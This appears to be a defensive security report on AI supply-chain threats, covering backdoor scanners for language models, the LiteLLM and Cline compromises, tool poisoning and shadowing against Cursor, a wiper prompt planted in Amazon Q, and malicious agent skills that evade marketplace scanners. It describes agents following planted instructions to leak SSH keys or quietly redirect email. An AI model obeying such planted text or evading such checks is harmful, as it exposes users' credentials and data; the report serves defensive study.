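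More complicated behaviour, such as misreading the totals on certain invoices, might also need more than 250 documents. The study placed its documents straight into the training data, while a real attacker would first have to get them past the model maker's filters. Pages that end in hundreds of random tokens are probably easy to remove, but pages designed to teach a subtler behaviour might not be.

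### Searching a model for backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for models whose weights are available. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and the scanner uses this to find the trigger. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 different settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and tests whether each one affects the model as a trigger would. Triggers tend, for example, to make the output more predictable and to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change.

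The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13.

The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger, but its last step depends on the type of behaviour the backdoor produces. It used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so detecting an altered invoice total would require a separate score. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could make a backdoor harder to find by training it to respond only to the exact trigger, or could use a trigger that depends on context.

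*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, though not of the complete tool. The test model's backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs had anything to do with the backdoor, which suggests that the method will struggle when the trigger is a topic or a tone.

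Another approach compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to summarise the difference on one page, listing the words that the fine-tuning affected most. A language model then read the page along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The main backdoor tested made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong host. The method wrongly flagged seven of 320 clean models (2.2 per cent). Its success at detecting backdoored models depended heavily on what the backdoor changed.

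| Backdoor | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Sends requests to a host with a different ending | 40 of 47 |
| The same, with an ending not used in designing the method | 14 of 16 |
| Sends requests to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Adds an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| Changes one character of the host name | 0 of 12 |
| Main backdoor, trained as an adapter | 0 of 48 |

Adapters, a popular way to fine-tune models, add a small set of weights without replacing the original ones. A check that needs less computation compared the original and fine-tuned models' word probabilities on six example tasks, and found 46 of the 47 main backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters. The failure to detect any one-character changes is troubling for a company that processes invoices, because a fraudster may need to change only one digit. Bulut did not test attackers who knew about the method, and nearly all the models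 had only 270 million parameters.

False-alarm rates can also depend on how the clean models were trained. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every backdoor in the study, but in one test it flagged two of six clean models because they had learned at a slower rate than the others. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both errors. Public repositories contain models trained in many different ways, so rates measured on one laboratory's models may not hold there. Even at Bulut's 2.2 per cent, a scan of 3.27 million repositories would produce about 72,000 false alarms. The same rate would be tolerable for a company checking one update from one supplier.

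Other tests are less encouraging. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to avoid detection, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches for it often turned up jailbreaks instead. *ToxScreen* (2026) warns that finding a phrase that makes a model misbehave does not prove that someone planted it.

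A backdoor may be easier to detect as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that probes of a model's internal activations have done this almost perfectly in controlled experiments. The probes might not work on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

### Whether backdoored models are rare

Investigators regularly find malicious model files. In October 2026, Antipov reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that fake copies of the Qwen2 model on Hugging Face were mining cryptocurrency for an attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. SecuriTricks' *Poisoning the well* (2026) describes repositories that hosted malware for other campaigns, as well as hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, a site for sharing agent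 extensions.

Harm to companies from backdoored models is much harder to document than harm from malware in model files. The detection studies mostly use models that researchers poisoned themselves. Poor detection alone could explain the lack of known victims, so their absence is very weak evidence that backdoored models are rare. Malware has to do something on the computer, such as contacting the attacker, and security teams know what that looks like. But a backdoored model that misreads one invoice in a thousand seems to be making an ordinary mistake. A clerk who noticed would correct the total, and nobody would examine the weights. Even if an investigator did, the available tools work best on simple backdoors in small models.

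The effort the attack takes is a better reason to think so. A criminal who can persuade a company to load a malicious file can take over the machine immediately. With a backdoor, the criminal has to train a model, wait for a company to give it a useful job and then get the trigger into its input. The person behind timdedid wanted a trigger that would hijack agents, and wrote it in plain text in a template. Ordinary criminals probably have little need for poisoned weights while such simple methods work.

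This argument is weaker for an intelligence service with a particular target, which might accept the extra work for an attack that leaves no malicious code to find. It will also weaken for criminals if scanners get better at catching bad files and templates. Either way, the manufacturer can protect its payments by checking each scanned total against the purchase record, which will catch many wrong totals whether they come from an attacker or a misreading.

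## Compromised software packages and connected AI services

A malicious software package can steal credentials within minutes of its release, whereas a backdoor in a model has no effect until something triggers it. In 2026 attackers repeatedly tampered with packages like those the invoice assistant depends on. They compromised LiteLLM, a popular open-source AI gateway, twice.

### How a package reaches production

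LiteLLM's developers keep their source code on GitHub. To release a version, they use a build pipeline, an automated system that fetches the code, tests it, packs it into a file and uploads it to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The pipeline needs credentials to do this. A customer's build system then uses a tool called pip to download the package and any packages it depends on. Many companies put the result into a Docker image, a file that contains a program and everything it needs to run, and copy that image to their servers.

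Usually nobody at the company reads the new code. If the build instructions list LiteLLM without a version, pip fetches the newest one, so a malicious release can reach a server without anyone deciding to upgrade. Some companies don't know they use LiteLLM, because an agent framework or tool server they installed depends on it.

A Python package can also run code even if no program uses it. When Python starts, it reads any path files (`.pth`) among its installed packages and executes certain lines in them. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that this behaviour is well documented but attackers keep using it.

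A gateway is an especially good target because it holds keys. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, explains that LiteLLM lets programs call more than 100 model services in one format and stores the providers' keys in a database. Criminals can easily profit from these keys by running models at the account owners' expense, a practice known as LLMjacking.

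### March 2026: a security scanner exposes a publishing token

The first LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline. According to Trend Micro, an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's pipeline in late February and stole an access token. Aqua disclosed this on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. It did not replace them all at once, and later said that attackers might have seen some of the new ones.

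On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to tamper with the component that runs Trivy in other projects' pipelines. Projects can select a release of this component by its tag, a label such as a version number. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags to code that stole credentials, so projects using those tags began receiving the malicious code without changing the version they had selected.

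Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame the attack on three weaknesses on LiteLLM's side: a shared build environment, long-lived credentials and a Trivy dependency without a fixed version. The project kept its PyPI publishing token in an environment variable, which other programs in the same build could read. A maintainer confirmed in *Tell HN*, a discussion thread about the attack, that the token had been sent to Trivy. The maintainers' accounts had two-factor authentication, but the token worked without it.

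On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline and leaving its source code on GitHub unchanged. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that both versions had malicious code in the gateway's server file. Version 1.82.8 also had a path file, so the code ran whenever Python started. The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

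Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the malware's discovery to a crash. The path file started a second copy of Python, which read the same file and started a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Without that bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM reports that the packages were live from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Snyk puts the time before quarantine at about three hours. Dholakia and Jaff add that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00 UTC. This deletion was separate from the quarantine and may explain why some accounts give longer periods.

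The 40-minute estimate comes with a start time and stayed the same in LiteLLM's later account, but LiteLLM has a reason to prefer a short estimate. Companies checking their own records don't need to choose between the two estimates, because LiteLLM tells users to investigate any installation or upgrade between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, which covers both.

The number of victims is harder to establish. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security firm Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 files. These included 118,829 dumps of data from build machines, which the firm linked to 2,488 business domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines. CloudSEK's pipeline figure is suspiciously close to the number of files in the archive. If it came from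 that file count, it greatly overstates the number of pipelines, because most of the files were not dumps from build machines.

Some of the stolen data may also have come from other attacks in the campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) links the LiteLLM attack to earlier attacks on Trivy, packages in the JavaScript registry npm, and the Checkmarx scanner KICS. It also links the attack to malicious versions of the telnyx package that appeared three days later. Australian police have since charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP.

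### October 2026: the official pipeline publishes malware

LiteLLM paused releases for a week after the March attack. Its *v1.83.0* describes a forensic review with the outside firms Mandiant and Veria Labs, and a pipeline rebuilt from scratch with isolated environments and short-lived credentials. LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images so customers could check where the images came from.

The second attack began outside this pipeline, when a developer committed a configuration file to a public LiteLLM repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running coding agents (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). The team soon noticed, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

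The tool's agents needed a GitHub credential to propose code changes. LiteLLM had given them its GitHub organisation owner's token from GitHub's command-line program, though it could have used a separate account with access to a few repositories. On 10 October, four and a half months after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the tool and take the token, gaining an owner's access to every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to authenticate again before sensitive changes, but not when they use a command-line token.

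The attacker spent the next 11 days collecting more credentials. They added code to internal repositories that made the build system send out its secrets, which gave them two engineers' tokens. They also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to model providers.

To publish malware, the attackers had to change the repository that controls releases to fetch LiteLLM from a malicious copy. They first proposed the change through the normal process but could not get it approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the change directly.

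A release also needed a second approval, usually from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. To publish fixes more often, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week to let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang notes that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, and thinks the attacker used two identities to leave fewer signs in the audit log.

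LiteLLM version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) describes two malicious programs inside it. One stole credentials, including the provider keys saved in the gateway. The other checked a GitHub page every hour for new code to run, so deleting the first program would not have ended the attacker's access. As in March, a path file ran the malware whenever Python started.

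The cloud-security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the release (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Automated builds can download a package many times, so the number of affected organisations is probably much lower. But some thefts clearly succeeded, because within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

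### Who was exposed each time

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How they reached PyPI | Direct upload with a stolen publishing token | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI (UTC) | From 10:39, for about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or three hours (Snyk) | 11:39 to 13:23 |
| Official Docker images | Not affected | Malicious from 11:46 to 14:20 |
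| LiteLLM's paid services | Its hosted cloud service was not affected | Its private enterprise release was not affected |

In March, the official Docker image was safe because LiteLLM built it from a fixed list of package versions. Customers who built their own images during the attack were at risk if their build instructions listed LiteLLM without a version number.

In October the compromised pipeline built the Docker images as well as the Python package. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the four affected tags as `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. A company that downloaded `main-stable` hoping for a well-tested version would have received the malware. The Docker images stayed up nearly an hour longer than the Python package because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

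If the manufacturer's gateway had been LiteLLM, running it from the official Docker image would have protected the company in March. In October, running that image could have let attackers steal the keys for both of the company's model providers if the server had fetched one of those tags during the attack. Pinning the image to a hash would have protected the company both times, provided it had not pinned the malicious version.

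### Why the March repairs did not prevent the October attack

The repairs mostly addressed how the attackers had got in before. Short-lived credentials made it harder to steal a publishing token and upload a package directly. But the October attacker did not need a token because, as LiteLLM acknowledges, its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. The signing introduced after March did not help, because a valid signature shows only that an image came from the pipeline.

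At first, the approval rules on the release repository blocked the attacker's proposal and forced the attacker to make a more conspicuous change. But an owner could switch the rules off, and nobody acted on the change before the malware was public. Better monitoring might have stopped the attack at this point.

The isolated environments protected the release pipeline from the tools that ran inside it, such as Trivy. They did not cover an experimental agent tool elsewhere in the company, which held an owner's token. This seems the most important failure, because that token gave control over everything the March repairs had protected. If LiteLLM had revoked the master key in May, the attack could not have happened as it did. Giving the agents a token for only a few repositories would have greatly limited it.

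Aqua made a similar mistake when it replaced Trivy's credentials. Both companies knew about a leak and believed they were dealing with it, but an attacker could still access a working credential.

### Cline: from a planted instruction to an unauthorised release

Neither LiteLLM attack required a model to follow a planted instruction. The compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent, combined prompt injection with a supply-chain attack.

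Cline's maintainers used an AI agent to sort the issues, or bug reports, that people filed on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the software running the agent put the issue's title into the agent's prompt. The agent could also run commands on the build machine, so an instruction planted in a title could make it install and run an attacker's code.

The agent's job did not have access to Cline's publishing tokens, but it shared a cache with the job that published nightly releases. The cache stored installed packages so that later jobs could start faster. Code running in the agent's job could replace these packages with altered ones, which could read the publishing tokens when the release job loaded them.

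The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this route and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. He tested the planted instruction on a copy of the repository, not on Cline's own. He published the details on 9 February after more than five weeks without an answer, and Cline promptly removed the agent. According to Khan, someone else had already found his test and used the method against the real repository to obtain publishing credentials.

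On 17 February an attacker used a valid token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. Cline had tried to revoke its tokens after Khan's disclosure but had deleted the wrong one. The new version added one instruction, which installed the AI agent OpenClaw on the user's machine. The release stayed available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times.

OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the direct harm was small, but the attacker could have delivered a credential stealer in the same way. The attacker needed only a GitHub account and a sentence in a bug report to start. A company that uses agents to sort public messages should not let those agents share a machine or cache with its release process.

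### Packages that a model invents

An attacker can get malicious code installed without compromising an existing project. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If an attacker registers the invented name and uploads malware under it, the next person or agent to follow the recommendation will install the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

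In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. About 20 per cent of the packages the models recommended did not exist, with average rates of at least 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names.

Attackers can exploit this because models often invent the same name more than once. When the researchers repeated a sample of prompts that had produced invented names, 43 per cent of those names appeared in all ten repetitions. An attacker can therefore ask a model common programming questions, record the names it invents and register those that recur.

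The models in the study are old, and current ones probably invent package names less often. Agents can also search a registry before installing anything, which catches an invented name unless an attacker has already registered it. A person reading a model's suggestion might notice an unfamiliar package, but an agent with permission to install software can install and run it without anyone checking.

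A company's own documentation can also contain unclaimed names. Some websites have an `llms.txt` file, which directs language models to useful pages and may include instructions for using the company's software. In August 2026 researchers found that these files on 120 domains referred to names nobody owned. An attacker could register such a name and control what it provides. This resembles the reuse of abandoned Hugging Face account names.

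An agent has good reason to trust its supplier's official documentation, and the reference would look ordinary to a filter that screens for suspicious instructions. The 120 domains are only opportunities for attack, because an attacker must still register the name and an agent must still act on the reference. Companies can remove the risk on their own sites by checking that they or the rightful owners control all the names in their documentation that agents are meant to use.

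### Salesloft Drift: theft through a connected service

A company can also lose data through an online service without installing anything malicious. Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft, chats with visitors on companies' websites. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Drift held an access token for each connection that let it use the company's Salesforce data.

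Google's threat-intelligence team reported that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. An investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. The attacker later reached Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens from them.

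Salesforce received valid requests from an application that each customer had approved, so the attackers didn't need to fool the chat agent or steal a customer's password. The attack would have worked even if the model had resisted every planted instruction. The manufacturer's finance system similarly accepts any request made with the assistant's token.

The attacker searched the exported records for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys and passwords, which customers had sometimes pasted into support requests. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the data taken from its account and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. Credentials stolen through the chat service could let the attacker into systems that had never been connected to it.

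Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, which stopped access to Salesforce through them. The companies could not recover the data already stolen, so each customer had to search its own records for exposed credentials and replace any it found. A customer that had given Drift access only to the records it needed would have had less to search, and one that had disconnected Drift when it stopped using the service would have had no live token to steal.

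## Compromised plugins, tool servers and skills

Attackers can use plugins, tool servers and skills to mislead a model, because the makers of these components write text that goes into its context window. The malicious part can be a paragraph of ordinary English. The attackers behind the LiteLLM and Drift thefts did not need to mislead a model.

Skills are the clearest example because they are mainly written instructions. Janus and Simpson (2026) report in *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* that Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025 and that OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot soon adopted it.

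Malware scanners can search any scripts in a skill for known malicious code. They are much less useful against an instruction like "send invoices over £10,000 to this address for approval". That could be a sensible rule or fraud, depending on whether the address belongs to the finance director or a stranger, and nothing in the skill shows whose it is.

### Prompt injection, supply-chain attack or both

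An attack counts here as a supply-chain attack if its harmful part arrives in a component the company installed or connected. It counts as prompt injection if it would fail against a model that ignored the attacker's text. Some attacks are both. A more resistant model helps only with prompt injection, while checking components helps only with supply-chain attacks. The hidden comment in Azure DevOps was only prompt injection, because Microsoft's tool server was genuine and passed on a stranger's text.

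Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) coined the term "tool poisoning" for instructions hidden in a tool's description. The company's researchers built a tool that added two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. The tool's description also directed the model to read Cursor's configuration file and the user's private SSH key, and to put their contents in an extra field of the tool call. Cursor did so. It first asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the part of the input that contained the key. This attack meets both conditions. The maker of an adding tool has no authority over which files the agent opens.

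A component can also become malicious after a company has approved it. Some agents ask the user to approve a tool server only once, at installation, and the server's maker can change its tool descriptions later. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. Any malicious update is a supply-chain attack, but it only counts as prompt injection too if it depends on the model following new text.

One tool's text can also change how an agent uses another tool. Researchers call this shadowing. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted tool server that sent email and a malicious one that added numbers. The adding tool's description included a claim that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, it sent the message to the attacker's address without mentioning the change. Both conditions hold here too. Cursor didn't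 have to call the malicious tool, so a list of the tools it used would have looked normal, although the call's details would have included the wrong recipient. Willison treats shadowing as a confused-deputy problem. The invoice assistant is vulnerable to shadowing because its mail and finance tool servers come from different makers.

Finally, an attacker can publish a component under a misleading name. The security firm Koi (2026) found 29 malicious skills with names close to that of the official tool for ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw's skills. ClawHub removed one of them on 3 February 2026, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a renamed variant was still available and had nearly 100 installations. On another marketplace, installing a skill silently replaced any existing skill of the same name, even if someone else had written it. Publishing a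 malicious lookalike is a supply-chain attack, and whether it is also prompt injection depends on the component's contents.

### postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark's service to send email from their own software. Postmark had written a tool server that let agents use the service and published the code on GitHub, but not on npm. On 15 September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company uploaded a copy to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp.

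According to Koi, which discovered the attack, the postmark-mcp package worked normally for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that blind-copied every email to an outside address. The agent called the tool correctly, the email reached the right recipient, and the tool server reported success. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) notes that the attack was in the code and did not use prompts. This made it purely a supply-chain attack, and a model with perfect resistance to planted instructions would not have prevented the copying.

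The package was legitimate for about two days, although Koi presents the case as a warning that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. Snyk dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September. That is hardly enough time to earn a reputation, so people probably installed the package because of Postmark's name. Postmark called it an impersonation and said it was not involved.

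The scale of the theft is also uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Koi offers a guess of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. It assumes that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, representing 300 organisations that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. As with LiteLLM, the download count probably overstates the number of users.

Snyk advised companies to block the attacker's domain on their networks, but this would probably not have stopped the copied emails. The tool server sent each message to Postmark, which delivered it to every address listed, so the only connection through the company's firewall would have been to Postmark. Snyk's other advice, to search the email logs for the attacker's domain, was more useful. After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm, but existing installations kept copying email until someone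 removed them.

### The Amazon Q extension

The postmark-mcp attack affected only people who installed an unofficial package. Two months earlier, an attacker had planted destructive instructions in an official release of the Amazon Q extension, which adds a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to the Visual Studio Code editor.

SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) relays the account of someone who claimed responsibility for the attack. This person said they proposed a change to the extension's public code on 13 July 2025, obtained administrator credentials, and got the planted prompt into version 1.84.0, released on 17 July. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the attack to a GitHub token in its build system that had more permissions than it needed. The attacker used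 the token to add code to the repository, and the release process included it automatically.

The planted code started Amazon Q's command-line agent and gave it a prompt, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) describes the prompt as a request to "clean" the system by deleting local files, cloud storage, servers and user accounts. This was both a supply-chain attack and a prompt injection, because it arrived in a component and could succeed only if the model followed the prompt. The model also had little to indicate that the prompt was malicious, because the agent received it where a user's request would normally go. A defence that marks emails and web pages as untrusted would therefore not have marked it.

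AWS reports that the attacker's code reached customers but could not run because of a syntax error. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0, replaced the credentials and issued version 1.85.0. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that total covers every version, so the number who received 1.84.0 is certainly lower. Customers who installed only official extensions and checked the publisher's name would still have received the planted code. LiteLLM's customers similarly received malware when the project's own pipeline published version 1.107.0 on 21 October 2026.

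### Why the ClawHub counts differ

Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub grew from fewer than 2,000 skills in January 2026 to nearly 50,000 in April. Anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish there. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers uploaded 386 malicious skills.

Most of these skills came with long, professional-looking instructions and a prerequisites section claiming that the skill needed a helper program. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not scan, and Mac users got a command to paste into a terminal. Both delivered malware, and the Mac version stole passwords, browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack was ordinary deception delivered through a component, but it was also prompt injection when an agent followed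 the steps for its user.

The security firms Koi and Antiy published counts within days of each other. Snyk's researchers published a third. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, describes it in detail.

| Who counted, in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 then on ClawHub | 341 |
| Antiy, up to 5 February | ClawHub's whole history, including skills it had removed | 1,184 |
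| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February | 3,984 from ClawHub and another marketplace, skills.sh | 76 |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 |

Antiy's total is the largest mainly because it covers everything ever uploaded. Twelve accounts uploaded all 1,184 packages, and two of them uploaded 1,067. The figure therefore mostly reflects how much two accounts uploaded, and is a poor guide to how many attackers there were or what a visitor to ClawHub would find. Koi's count more than doubled in two weeks, but the marketplace nearly quadrupled, so the malicious share fell from about 12 per cent to under 8 per cent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have the lowest count because people confirmed each case by hand, and they acknowledge that it is an undercount.

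Another number in circulation, 1,467, is the number of skills with any security flaw, or 36.8 per cent of the sample, although Snyk (2026) put "1467 Malicious Payloads" in the headline of its first post about the study. The number to quote for confirmed malware in this study is 76. Of the 1,467 skills, 534 had a flaw that Snyk rates as critical. The lower ratings cover behaviour such as reading outside web pages or having access to money, which many legitimate skills need. The manufacturer's invoice-matching skill could easily get such a rating for doing its job. The post also put the share of ClawHub skills containing hard-coded passwords or keys at 10.9 per cent, but the technical report lists only 34 such skills, which is under 1 per cent.

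In a wider survey published in July, the antivirus maker ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*). Over the first half of 2026, the number ESET considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000. Public collections of skills also grew enormously in those months, so the fivefold rise in malicious skills does not necessarily mean that a typical skill became more dangerous. The malicious skills made up about a third of 1 per cent of the 900,000 examined, far below the malicious share on ClawHub in early February.

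These figures don't measure the risk to companies directly. Attackers on ClawHub mostly wanted cryptocurrency, and Janus and Simpson concede that OpenClaw may not be in most corporate systems. But companies use coding agents that also accept skills. And 17 of the malicious skills Koi found were disguised as connectors for Google Workspace, which many offices use for email and documents.

### Changing a skill after its audit

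Orca Security tested whether a skill could pass a marketplace's audits and then turn malicious. The test used a prominent, unnamed marketplace that fetches skills from their authors' GitHub repositories. The marketplace scanned each skill when it first appeared and again when it became popular.

The researchers submitted a harmless skill, waited for it to pass, and then added malicious instructions to the repository. The marketplace kept displaying the clean result. They also found that anyone could raise a skill's installation count by sending simple web requests, so they added several thousand false installations to theirs. Real users then installed it, and the marketplace flagged it only after it had spread widely.

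A second skill looked harmless but had the agent quietly install another that replaced a popular skill maintained by the marketplace's operator. In a third attack, the author waits until people are using an initially safe skill and then makes it malicious. The marketplace's update command refreshed every installed skill at once, and users could not inspect the changes or keep an old version of an individual skill.

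Orca's skills did no damage, but they reported the address and name of each machine on which the agent had run the planted code. This is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the machines belonged to people who were using the marketplace normally. However, it covers only one marketplace at one time, and the operator could easily fix some of the weaknesses, for example by authenticating installation counts and warning users when two skills have the same name.

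### Can marketplaces vet their way out?

Operators of phone app stores have fought malicious uploads for years with automated analysis, manual checks and user reports, and Antiy thinks skill marketplaces need a similar system. ClawHub has built part of one. After the February attacks it removed hundreds of skills and began hiding any skill that more than a few users reported. It then added two scanners, VirusTotal and its own ClawScan.

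Scanning has not been reliable. Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. One contained a known malicious command followed by 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. JFrog had exposed this skill in March, yet in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and anyone could download it. Two others, published in May, used almost the same false prerequisites as the skills from February. ClawHub passed one and gave no verdict on the other.

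A fourth skill, money-radar, contained no conventional malware. It offered advice on banks and brokers, with instructions for the agent to always use links that earned the publisher a commission. The skill fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's server each time someone used it, so the publisher could change the list at any time. A company that used such a skill to choose suppliers would get biased advice that a malware scanner would not detect.

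*The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes how the security consultancy Trail of Bits used four malicious skills to get past ClawHub's scanners, the three on skills.sh, and one from Cisco. Three of the skills took less than an hour in total to create. One of these hid its malicious code in a compiled file next to a readable, harmless version of the same program. The fourth skill took a few hours because it had to get past a language model. It redirected a developer's package downloads to a server the attacker could control, and its comments described the server as a company mirror. Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged the address as low risk and rated the skill safe.

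An attacker can run the same scanner privately and revise a skill until it passes, just as they can refine a planted email against a commercial model. A stricter scanner could reject legitimate skills, because some of them do things that look malicious. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's own skills for Office documents load a compiled library into another program, a common malware technique. The scanner accepted the file's explanation for this, as it had accepted the consultancy's false explanation.

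Trail of Bits concludes that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. Its test supports this for attackers who try to evade detection. Neither that test nor Unit 42's five examples shows what share of ordinary malicious uploads the scanners stop. Scanning would still be worthwhile if it stopped hundreds of near-identical copies of a malicious skill.

Snyk is more optimistic, reporting that its critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100 per cent of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular on skills.sh. The first result is close to circular, because people confirmed only skills that the scanner had already flagged, so a malicious skill that it missed could not lower the score. The second is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. With 500 new skills a day, that would mean up to about 15 false alarms daily, which a small team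 could check. Snyk's proposal to hold flagged skills until a person has checked them therefore seems practical, even if some malicious skills would still get through.

Checking publishers' identities would stop only some attacks. Requiring a week-old GitHub account would not stop a patient criminal, but banning an account can remove hundreds of skills at once when 12 accounts have uploaded them all. If npm had reserved Postmark's name for Postmark, the fake tool server could not have used it. Janus and Simpson want publishers to sign their skills cryptographically so that agents can reject altered copies. Signatures would help against impersonators and tampered downloads, but Amazon's release process would presumably have signed the altered extension.

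Human review of every new skill before publication would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. Snyk counted more than 500 new skills a day in early February. Reading 500 skills at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours, or a day's work for about 16 people. A large company could afford this more easily than an open-source project. Reviewers would also have to read every update, because a careful attacker would put the harmful change in one.

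Reviewers do not see every change to a skill's behaviour. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9 per cent of ClawHub skills depended on outside material that could control their behaviour while they ran. One of these skills, for a website for agents called Moltbook, checked for new instructions every few hours and downloaded them. Whoever ran the site could have redirected every agent with the skill installed without changing the copy that reviewers had approved on ClawHub. A marketplace could ban such downloads, but this would also exclude legitimate skills that need current information.

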